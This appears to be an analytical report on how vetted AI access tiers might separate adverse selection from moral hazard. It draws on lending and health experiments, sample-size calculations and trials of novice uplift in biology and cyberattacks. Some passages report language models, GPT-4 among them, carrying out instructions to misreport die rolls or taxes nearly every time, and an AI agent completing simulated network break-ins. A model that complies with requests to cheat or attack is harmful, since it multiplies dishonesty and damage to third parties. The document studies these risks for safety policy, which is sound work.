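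Of those who received a letter, 5,028 people (8.7 percent) applied and 4,348 got loans. Loan officers approved each application and set the maximum loan before the software revealed the contract rate, and the branch manager mentioned the reward only when the paperwork was complete. Karlan and Zinman checked that applicants had not known about the contract rate or the reward beforehand. People assigned a lower contract rate were no more likely to apply, and nobody with an approved loan turned it down.

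| Borrowers differ in | Borrowers share | Isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rate | Contract rate and reward | Who applied | More default at higher rates in all eight estimates, none statistically significant |
| Contract rate | Offer rate and reward | Conduct after borrowing | More default at higher rates in seven of eight estimates, one marginally significant |
| Reward | Offer rate and contract rate | Conduct after borrowing | 13 to 21 percent less default with the reward |

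A simple model explains why each of the three should matter. A borrower puts a loan of 1 into some project and repays only if it succeeds. The expected gain is

gain = π × (Y − (1 + r) + C) − C − e

where π is the probability of success, Y is what a success brings in, r is the interest rate, C is what defaulting costs the borrower, and e is effort. More effort raises π, so the term in brackets is the borrower's stake in succeeding. A higher rate shrinks that stake. The reward enlarges it, because a borrower who defaults also loses a year of cheap loans.

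The same formula determines who applies. Suppose all projects have the same average return, but the riskier ones pay more when they succeed and fail more often. If defaulting costs less than repaying, riskier borrowers expect to pay less, so a higher rate drives away the safest borrowers first. If defaulting costs more than repaying, the riskiest borrowers leave first and selection is advantageous.

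The reward produced the clearest result. It lowered the average share of a borrower's debt that was overdue in a given month by 1.9 percentage points from 9 percent, the average share of months in arrears by 2.8 points from 22 percent, and the share of loans in collection by 2.5 points from 12 percent. Karlan and Zinman used these three figures to make a rough estimate that moral hazard explains 13 to 21 percent of default. The estimate covers only the default that this particular reward prevented. Larger discounts on future loans prevented more, about 4 percent of default for each percentage point off the monthly rate, so a more generous reward might have given a higher estimate.

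The contract rate is a less clean test of conduct than the reward, which leaves the current instalments unchanged. A lower rate makes the instalments smaller, so a borrower may repay because the loan has become affordable rather than because they are trying harder.

The evidence of selection was weak, but the selection effect was not necessarily small. In one estimate, each extra percentage point on the monthly offer rate went with 0.5 points more debt overdue. At the experiment's average discount of 3.5 percentage points, that would imply a difference of 1.75 points in debt overdue, almost as much as the reward prevented. The margin of error runs from just below zero to nearly 4 points. Even with more than 4,000 loans and an outcome that occurred often, the experiment was too imprecise to show how much selection there was.

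The design has two further limits. First, people who accept an expensive loan may be riskier by nature, or they may already expect to make little effort to repay, which is selection on moral hazard. The effect of the offer rate combines the two, and they could partly cancel out. Second, all the customers had borrowed before and repaid well, so the lender had already screened out many of the people whom adverse selection would bring in. The lender also sent 3,000 letters to strangers on a purchased mailing list, but only one of them borrowed. An AI company that ran the experiment only on long-standing customers would also miss many of the people whom adverse selection would bring in.

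### Being willing to pay and having paid

A demanding entry requirement might also change people after they have met it. Someone who has paid a large fee or spent weeks on an application may feel obliged to make it worthwhile. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, separated this possibility from selection with a two-step price. They sold Clorin, a chlorine solution that disinfects drinking water, door to door in Lusaka, Zambia. Aid organisations disagreed about whether to charge for such products. Some believed that paying for a product makes people use it more, which economists call a sunk-cost effect. But a price could also raise the rate of use among buyers by deterring households that would not have used the product.

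The sellers reached 1,004 households and offered each one a bottle at a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha (about $0.25 at the top). Households that agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a discount of at least 100 kwacha, and 40 percent of the envelopes made the bottle free. About two weeks later, surveyors returned, asked 890 of the households whether they had treated their water, and tested it with a chemical strip.

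Nearly 80 percent of households bought at 300 kwacha and about half bought at 800. Among buyers who paid the same final price, households were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be using Clorin for each additional 100 kwacha in the offer they had accepted. Among buyers who had accepted the same offer, the price they actually paid made no consistent difference, and the strip tests rule out an increase in use of more than about 1.9 percentage points per 100 kwacha paid. The estimated effects of paying something rather than nothing were positive but too imprecise to rely on.

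The price people accepted also provided information that a survey would have missed. When Ashraf and colleagues controlled for household characteristics such as education and wealth, the selection effect shrank by only about a tenth. Raising the price from the lowest level to the highest increased use among the selected households more than four times as much as choosing the same share of households by their characteristics. An AI provider may likewise learn more from the terms applicants will accept than from the details on their application forms.

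The test that compares a light application form with a heavy one assumes that the extra paperwork doesn't affect conduct after approval. A provider could check this by waiving the remaining paperwork for a random half of the applicants who had agreed to complete it. If the two halves later behaved alike, the paperwork would have affected only who joined. The Zambian result gives some reason to expect that outcome for small burdens, but it comes from a $0.25 purchase, which is poor evidence about an application that takes a company's legal department a month.

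Charging for a product does not always select for people who are more likely to use it. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, randomised the price at which prenatal clinics in Kenya sold mosquito nets to pregnant women. Women who got a net free were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. A hurdle that sorts people well for one product may not do so for another, so a provider of AI tools would have to test its own hurdles.

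### A lottery for the chance to apply

When a provider offers a tier at random, many people will ignore the offer. Researchers studying health insurance in Oregon dealt with this problem. In 2008 the state opened a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and drew about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. Winners got only the right to apply. Some never sent in the form, and others were ineligible. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) found in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that winners were about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to have insurance in the following year.

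Comparing the insured with the uninsured would reintroduce selection, so the researchers compared all lottery winners with all losers and divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in coverage, which was 0.25. Over about 18 months, losers averaged 1.02 emergency department visits and winners averaged roughly 0.1 more. That works out to about 0.4 extra visits for each person who got Medicaid because of the lottery.

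That figure applies only to compliers, the people who had Medicaid because they won. Always-takers would have got coverage even if they had lost, for example through pregnancy or disability, and never-takers would have gone without it even if they had won. Kowalski (2023), in *Reconciling Seemingly Contradictory Results from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, used the differences between these groups to explain why emergency visits rose in Oregon but fell after Massachusetts expanded insurance.

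Lottery winners without coverage are all never-takers, while losers without coverage are a mixture of never-takers and compliers. Subtracting the never-takers from the mixture shows how compliers behave without insurance, which allows the two groups to be compared. Kowalski found that the compliers were adversely selected relative to the never-takers, and concluded that insurance would have reduced the never-takers' emergency visits. That conclusion is an extrapolation, since nobody observed the never-takers with insurance.

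An AI provider could run this kind of lottery with invitations. Suppose it invites a random 100,000 of its 200,000 general users to join a higher tier, which the other 100,000 can still find on their own.

| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the tier | 30,000 users, 270 misuse the system (0.90%) | 10,000 users, 100 misuse it (1.00%) |
| Stayed in the general tier | 70,000 users, 140 misuse it (0.20%) | 90,000 users, 270 misuse it (0.30%) |
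| Total misusing accounts | 410 | 370 |

The table implies that, in each group of 100,000, 10,000 people join regardless, 20,000 join only if invited and 70,000 never join. Of the 270 misusing accounts among uninvited users who stayed out, about 140 belong to people who would never join. The other 130 belong to the 20,000 who join only if invited, so their misuse rate in the general tier is 0.65 percent. Among invited members, subtracting the misusing accounts of people who join regardless leaves 170 for the same 20,000, or 0.85 percent. Access therefore raised their misuse rate by 0.20 percentage points. Without access, their rate was 0.45 points higher than that of people who never join.

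The calculation assumes that an invitation affects conduct only by bringing people into the tier, and that nobody stays out because they were invited. It cannot show how the 70,000 would behave with access. A provider would need to know that before letting employers enrol their whole staff, as Anthropic does when it approves a Team plan for Defense Access, because such a policy gives access to people who would never have applied.

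### The lender's design in an access tier

A provider could copy the lender's method by varying monitoring instead of interest rates. It would invite randomly chosen users to a tier with either strict or light monitoring. Under strict monitoring, members list in advance the systems they will test, and a reviewer examines every flagged request the same day. Under light monitoring, members provide no list, and reviewers examine only a small sample of flagged requests. After people have accepted, the provider relaxes the monitoring for a random half of those who agreed to the strict terms. The misuse rates below are hypothetical.

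| Group | Terms offered | Terms received | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict monitoring | Strict monitoring | 0.30% |
| 2 | Strict monitoring | Light monitoring | 0.50% |
| 3 | Light monitoring | Light monitoring | 0.90% |

Groups 2 and 3 work under identical terms and differ only in the offer that brought them in, so the 0.40-point difference between them is the selection effect. Groups 1 and 2 accepted the same offer and differ only in how closely the provider watches them, so the 0.20-point difference between them is a change in conduct, or moral hazard. Two thirds of the total 0.60-point difference therefore comes from the kind of person that light monitoring attracts.

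The acceptance rates can be used to estimate those people's misuse rate. If 50 of every 100 invited users accept the strict terms, 80 accept the light ones, and everyone who accepts the strict terms would also have accepted the light ones, then 30 in every 100 join only when monitoring is light. Their misuse rate is (80 × 0.90 − 50 × 0.50) / 30, or about 1.6 percent.

The provider has to tell Group 2 that it has relaxed the monitoring. Members who still believe that someone reads every flagged request will behave like Group 1, and the experiment will detect no moral hazard even if there is a lot of it.

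Light monitoring may also lower the detection rate. If it catches only half of the misuse, Group 2's true rate of 0.50 percent will look like 0.25 percent. That is below Group 1's rate, so relaxing the monitoring will seem to have improved conduct. Researchers can solve this by keeping identical records for everyone and having a separate team check them later without knowing who was in which group. If members know about that later check, it will restrain them too, and the experiment will measure only the effect of the faster review and the list of systems.

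Loosening the terms by surprise works only once, because when users learn that the provider tends to loosen strict terms, people who want light monitoring will start accepting the strict offer. The provider can check whether people knew in advance, as Karlan and Zinman did, by confirming that those whose terms would be loosened were no more likely to accept than others given the same offer.

The three-group design also lacks a fourth group, whose members accept light monitoring and then get strict monitoring. Without it, the provider learns only how monitoring affects people who were willing to be watched closely, and these people may be the least tempted to misbehave. Monitoring could have a much larger effect on people who joined because it was light. The lender never raised a rate after a customer accepted, and a provider that tightened its terms without notice would anger honest members.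 The provider could warn everyone at the start that monitoring may become stricter, but the warning would deter some of the people it wants to study.

An AI provider could test a close counterpart to the reward for repaying. After approving new members, it could promise a random half of them faster reviews or a larger usage allowance if they go six months without a violation. Because nobody would know of the promise when applying, it could not affect who joined, and any difference in misuse between the two halves would be a change in conduct. This test does not require relaxing monitoring or safeguards, and it copies the part of the South African experiment that gave the clearest result.

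### How many accounts an experiment needs

The lender could detect differences with a few thousand loans because late payment was common. Misuse is rare, so an experiment needs many more accounts. The usual standard asks for 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. With 80 percent power, the experiment will detect a real difference of the assumed size four times out of five. With 5 percent significance, it will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty when there is none. For two misuse rates p₁ and p₂, the number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

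n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Accounts per group | Expected misusing accounts in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 321 and 257 |
| 0.9% and 0.5% | 6,800 | 61 and 34 |
| 0.5% and 0.3% | 15,600 | 78 and 47 |
| 2 and 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 2 and 1 in a million | 23.5 million | 47 and 24 |

Detecting a doubling in misuse takes about 70 misusing accounts in total, however rare misuse is. If misuse is a hundred times rarer, the provider needs a hundred times as many users to collect those 70 cases.

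These figures count people who have joined, so a provider would have to send many more invitations. If 8.7 percent of invited users accepted, as in South Africa, filling Groups 1 and 2 with 15,600 accounts each would take almost 360,000 invitations. A provider that notices only half of all misuse in every group would be comparing detected misuse rates of 0.25 and 0.15 percent, and would need about 31,300 accounts per group instead of 15,600.

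With 15,600 accounts in each group and the misuse rates above, the 95 percent range would run from about 0.06 to 0.34 points for moral hazard and from about 0.2 to 0.6 points for selection. The provider could be fairly confident that both effects exist but still be unsure which is larger.

Ordinary paid plans at a large AI company have enough users for such an experiment, and a broad vetted tier might too. The more restricted tiers may not. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, so one group of 15,600 accounts would take at least 208 organisations in Red Team Access or 624 in Specialized Access. There may not be 624 organisations in the world that test the control systems of power grids and payment networks.

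Organisations also have to enter the experiment whole, because colleagues share a contract and talk to one another. The lender had a similar constraint, and in the first two rounds it assigned the reward to whole branches. Colleagues tend to behave alike, so 75 people in one firm provide less information than 75 strangers. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per organisation and ρ measures how much more alike colleagues are than strangers. With m = 75 and a small ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.74, and each group needs about 360 organisations instead of 208.

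### Is it ethical to randomise access?

Only the lender could lose money in its experiment, and it had agreed to that risk, since customers got either the advertised rate or a better one. But if an AI provider relaxes safeguards for randomly chosen users and some of them commit fraud, the victims never agreed to take part. The experiment above can succeed only if misuse goes up. Moving Group 2 from strict to light monitoring raises its misuse rate by 0.20 percentage points, or about 31 more of its 15,600 accounts. A provider that runs the experiment because it suspects such an increase cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

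A provider can avoid much of this by using its current terms as the light ones and randomly assigning stricter ones. Group 3 gets the current terms, Group 1 gets closer monitoring, and Group 2 agrees to closer monitoring but ends up on the current terms. The experiment weakens nobody's safeguards, and the comparison between groups is the same. Honest members of Group 1 have to fill in lists and wait for reviews, but they accepted those terms. This design doesn't show what would happen if the provider loosened its current rules, because people may respond differently than if it tightened them by the same amount.

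Invitations and waiting times are also easier to defend. A provider with more qualified applicants than its reviewers can handle must make some of them wait, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than planned. If a provider reviewed applications in random order, it could compare applicants approved in March with those still waiting in June, and everyone would eventually get a decision. Defenders dealing with an active attack could skip the queue and stay out of the comparison. The weakness is that people waiting for approval have an extra reason to behave well, or may take their work to another company's model, so the waiting group may misuse the system less than general users.

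Providers also change their rules constantly without learning much from it. OpenAI, for instance, has moved the boundary between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red with successive releases. If a provider has already decided a looser rule is safe enough for everyone, giving it to a random half of its users a month early adds little risk and allows a clean comparison with the other half. This justifies only relaxations the provider would have made anyway, not loosening a rule to find out how dangerous that is.

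The provider could also study violations that do little harm, such as sharing a login with a colleague or testing a system that the member forgot to list. This would let it learn whether members become careless when monitoring is light, without harm to outsiders. If these violations occur at rates of 8 to 10 percent, the provider needs only 3,200 accounts per group, which is about 43 full organisations in Red Team Access, or about 75 after the correction for colleagues.

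Minor violations are useful only as far as they predict serious ones. The lender also relied on proxies, because it had no single measure of what a bad loan cost, but a late instalment is at least an early stage of default. Sharing a login does not lead to writing ransomware in the same way. A careless but honest engineer may often break small rules, while a criminal in the same tier follows them all to avoid attention. The experiment could then find a large moral hazard effect on minor violations without showing whether the terms affect serious misuse.

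### Rare and severe harms

Some misuse, such as an attack on a hospital network or help with a biological weapon, is too dangerous to provoke in an experiment and too rare to measure without provoking it. If one account in a million misused the tool this way and relaxed safeguards doubled that rate, the provider would need 47 million accounts in the experiment to detect the difference, and would have to let about 70 of them go ahead with the misuse.

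Even if n accounts produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 5,200 if there are no cases among 15,600 members, or 1 in 250 if there are none among the 750 members of ten full Red Team organisations. Both limits are far too high to be reassuring if a single case could kill people.

The provider also cannot assume that selection and moral hazard contribute to severe misuse in the same proportions as they do to minor misuse. Most people who are tempted to cut corners under light monitoring would never attack a hospital, whatever their access, so severe misuse may come mostly from people who planned it before they applied. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. A provider that tightened its vetting on this basis would be relying on a judgement about motives, even if it had run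 all these experiments.

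## Experiments that give people AI and observe what they do

Testing looser safeguards on a real product puts outsiders at risk. Researchers can avoid most of that risk by recruiting volunteers, giving AI to a random subset of them and setting tasks that harm nobody. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in what they do is an access effect. These experiments usually cannot show who would have sought out the AI, so they reveal little about adverse selection. They also tend to measure one part of the access effect at a time. Some measure moral hazard by recording how often people try to cheat when a machine can do it for them. Others measure uplift by setting everyone the same difficult task and recording how often they succeed.

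### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they hand a task to a machine in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). The project ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary for general readers, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

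In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group typed in the number to report for each possible roll. Another picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from, which could be honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the three delegation groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred, and about half did. Except for its first row, the last column covers only those who delegated. The figures are approximate, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

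| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest, first experiment | Honest, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Program with explicit rules | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| Program trained on examples | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
| Program given a goal | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

People cheated more when they could give the AI vaguer instructions. Köbis and colleagues think this is because people find it morally harder to ask for cheating outright. Someone who types "report 6 when the die shows 2" has to see themselves as a cheat, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But honesty fell by 20 points even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

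The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counts as honest, so a person who picked at random would look honest 14 percent of the time, about as often as the participants did. The choices were not random, though. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, gave a similar dial to 788 people. With the original labels, 31 percent chose the most dishonest position and 11 percent the honest one. When the labels read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 20 percent chose the most dishonest position and 30 percent the honest one. The explicit labels therefore reduced cheating, but 70 percent of the people who saw them still asked for at least some over-reporting. This study is the closest thing to a replication, but it isn't independent because two of the original researchers took part. It also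 had no group that reported its own rolls.

The second experiment shows a little about selection because it combined a free choice with a randomly assigned control group. In the control group, 5 percent cheated. Even if all such people belonged to the half who choose to delegate, only 10 percent of that half would have cheated when reporting for themselves. Selection can therefore account for at most 10 points of the cheating rate among those who delegated. That rate was 85 percent with the dial, so access to it explains at least 75 points. With explicit rules, the rate was 25 percent, so access explains at least 15 points. These bounds are rough, since each delegating group had only about 100 people.

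Other results from the same project hint that dishonest people might be more drawn to delegation if they had longer to think about it. In two later experiments, Köbis and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather do the task themselves in future, and 74 percent said yes. Honest people preferred this most strongly, so the people still delegating would be less honest than average. In a further study, participants who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Some people may therefore choose a tool because it is known to be permissive.

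### Whether the machine obeys

The programs in the first two experiments always did as instructed. To see whether a language model would, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and were paid extra for following the instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent.

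About 15 in every 100 instructions asked for full cheating, according to the people who wrote them. Human agents would have carried out about 6 of those 15 and GPT-4 about 14, so the same number of attempts would lead to more than twice as much full cheating with GPT-4.

The pattern held in a game where participants earned money and then declared it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26 percent of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 followed 61 percent. In this game, though, participants intended slightly more dishonesty when they delegated to a machine. They wanted it to declare 83 percent of their income, compared with 85 percent for a human agent.

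Köbis and colleagues also gave the most dishonest die-roll instructions to four models, with and without a warning. Without one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's message. A provider could hardly write such a ban in advance for every kind of misconduct.

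Because the instructions stayed the same while the warnings changed, this test measures how safeguards affect whether attempts succeed. A provider deciding whether to relax its safeguards also needs to know how many more people would ask for something harmful if they expected the model to agree. The nearest evidence comes from Engelmann and colleagues, who let half of their participants preview exactly what the program would report at each position of the dial. Those people tried 7.5 positions on average, against 2.8 for the others, but chose about the same amount of cheating, even though they knew the program would cheat for them. The program never refused anything, however, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model that used to refuse stops doing so.

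An AI might also increase attempts by suggesting them. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results of an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which people read advice before deciding whether to cheat. Advice that encouraged cheating raised dishonest behaviour by about 15 percent, and telling readers whether a person or a machine had written it made no difference.

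### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

Three trials published in 2026 measured uplift on security-relevant tasks. In all three, the researchers told participants what to attempt, so the results show only how successful the attempts were.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, in which people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming problems on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the research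 organisation RAND, run for the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants attempted three simulated multi-step break-ins.

| | Laboratory biology | Computer biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 157 novices and technical people |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Eight hours |
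| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | No AI |
| Main AI models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without | Mostly no significant difference |

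In the laboratory trial, four people finished with AI and five finished without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

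In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI of that generation probably helped somewhat but is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

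The computer study found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people with no science background answered most of the question sets, alternating between tasks with and without AI in a fixed pattern. The other 47, who had technical training, worked on the long programming problems, and the researchers assigned them at random.

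In the cyber trial, almost nobody completed the two harder break-ins, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a rise from, say, 10 to 28 percent takes about 71 novices in each group. The trial had about 78 people in each group, only some of them novices, so a real gain of this size could easily have missed statistical significance.

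AI helped novices most with the first steps of the break-ins. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Novices with AI in the laboratory experiment were also more likely to start each task. Outside an experiment, many people who consider doing something difficult and harmful give up before they have really started. Help with the early steps could therefore increase the number of serious attempts as well as successes, but a trial that pays people to take part cannot measure this.

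### Why physical work gave a smaller effect

On a computer test, a novice only has to give the correct answer, which can be copied from the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes routine laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published charts may miss. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the hand movements.

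Novices are also less able to spot bad advice, and may spend a week on an answer that an expert could discard in seconds. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The results differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. The computer study gave credit for each question, while the main laboratory result counted only people who finished several tasks. A small advantage on each task is hard to detect when very few people finish them all.

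The measured benefit of AI also depended on what information the comparison group had. On one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that the problem was based on. The group without AI scored 58 percent and the group with AI scored 53 percent, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right information, so the benefit would be smaller for a professional who already knows where to look.

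Many participants in the laboratory failed at planning as well as at hands-on work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for one task, which began with choosing materials and a method on the computer. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 AI users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most people seemed to fail at the practical work. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and 4 others used the wrong method, often after poor advice from a model. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent.

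If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who got the plan right, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because those 29 may also have been more careful or able than the rest, and so better at the practical work too. The selection problem remains because the trial randomised who got AI, but not who ended up with a good plan.

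### Results for older models

These trials used 2025 models, so their results put almost no upper limit on what later models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the laboratory participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. On one of the virology tests in the computer study, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts without it scored 22 percent. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own, according to the Hindustan Times. A novice who copied their answers would score about twice as high as the novices in the study.

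The change in cyber was even greater. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the RAND challenges, which almost everyone had failed a few months before, using Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The demonstration had no comparison group, and in one case a model built on progress that an earlier model had left on the target.

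A chatbot's user has to carry out the steps it suggests, so the user's skill limits the result, while an agent carries out the steps itself and its user mainly needs the intent. As agents take over more of the work, the uplift AI gives novices in cyber may grow very quickly, and the number of successful attacks will depend more on how many people try. Moral hazard and adverse selection therefore matter more than they did when most would-be attackers lacked the skill.

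Models improve so quickly that any published trial is out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate had continued, the length would have grown about tenfold between August 2025, when the trial's newest models appeared, and December 2026.

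Safeguards have changed too, so a newer model does not necessarily give every user more uplift. The filters on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, stopped every general-access run on CyScenarioBench. The laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so its conditions were closer to a vetted tier than to an ordinary account. A 2025 trial with weak safeguards may therefore overstate the uplift a general user can get from a current model and greatly understate the uplift a vetted user can get.

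### From volunteers to members of a tier

The people in these experiments had no wish to harm anyone. A trial can estimate how many of 1,000 such people would succeed if they all tried, but a provider also needs to know how many of its users would try. The die-roll experiments do measure attempts, but the most anyone could expect to gain by cheating was about 25 cents. Larger sums would tempt more people but make some more careful. The die-roll task predicts some real misconduct, such as dodging fares on public transport, but that is very different from breaking into a company's network.

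The experiments also left out punishment. No participant could lose an account, a job or a reputation, so the results show how people respond to temptation when no penalty deters them. A security professional who has given a provider their passport and their employer's name would probably respond less than the volunteers did. People who seek out a permissive tool because they expect to be tempted by it might respond more. Choosing a tool for this reason is called selection on moral hazard. In Köbis and colleagues' second experiment, people who chose to delegate cheated about as much as those who had to, which is some evidence against such selection, at least when the choice takes a few seconds and is free.

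AI could also give vetted users more or less uplift than other users. Vetted tiers admit mostly skilled people, and in the cyber trial technical participants gained less from AI than novices did. But skilled users may also know better how to get useful work out of a model. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. It raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and most gains were larger among apprentices who knew more about AI. The study shows how far AI can extend the abilities of people with relevant training on ordinary computing tasks.

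Another difficulty is that the trials compared AI with no AI, but someone refused a vetted tier can still use the general one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the people with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and about one in five of all AI users had to ask at least three more times. Because refusals hindered people so little, removing them would have added little to what general users could already do.

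A trial could measure the difference between tiers directly by recruiting applicants to the vetted tier and giving them all the same current model, with general safeguards for a random half and vetted-tier safeguards for the rest. They could work on harmless practice targets.

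## Providers' counts of banned accounts

Unlike the volunteers in these trials, the people in AI companies' enforcement records apparently meant to misuse the tools, since each record begins with an account the company closed for breaking its rules. But these records leave out misusers the company missed and users who did nothing wrong, and any comparison between tiers needs both groups.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

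The most detailed public analysis of banned-account records is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had identified them. It leaves out other accounts banned in that period because there was too little detail about what the user had done. The researchers matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found 13,873 actions across 482 techniques.

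They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to give the harmful help requested, and an interface that can automate actions, such as Claude Code or the API |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

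Risk formulas in cybersecurity usually multiply such factors, so a zero in any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because someone who has built working malware deserves attention even if nobody has identified a victim. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether the attack will succeed, so it is not an estimate of expected harm.

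Most of the users were preparing attacks rather than carrying them out. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to write malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Verizon, the telecommunications company, analysed nearly the same data for its annual report on data breaches. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This suggests that people mostly used AI to do familiar things faster, though a novice may still be unable to use a familiar technique without help.

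### Skill and risk among people already caught

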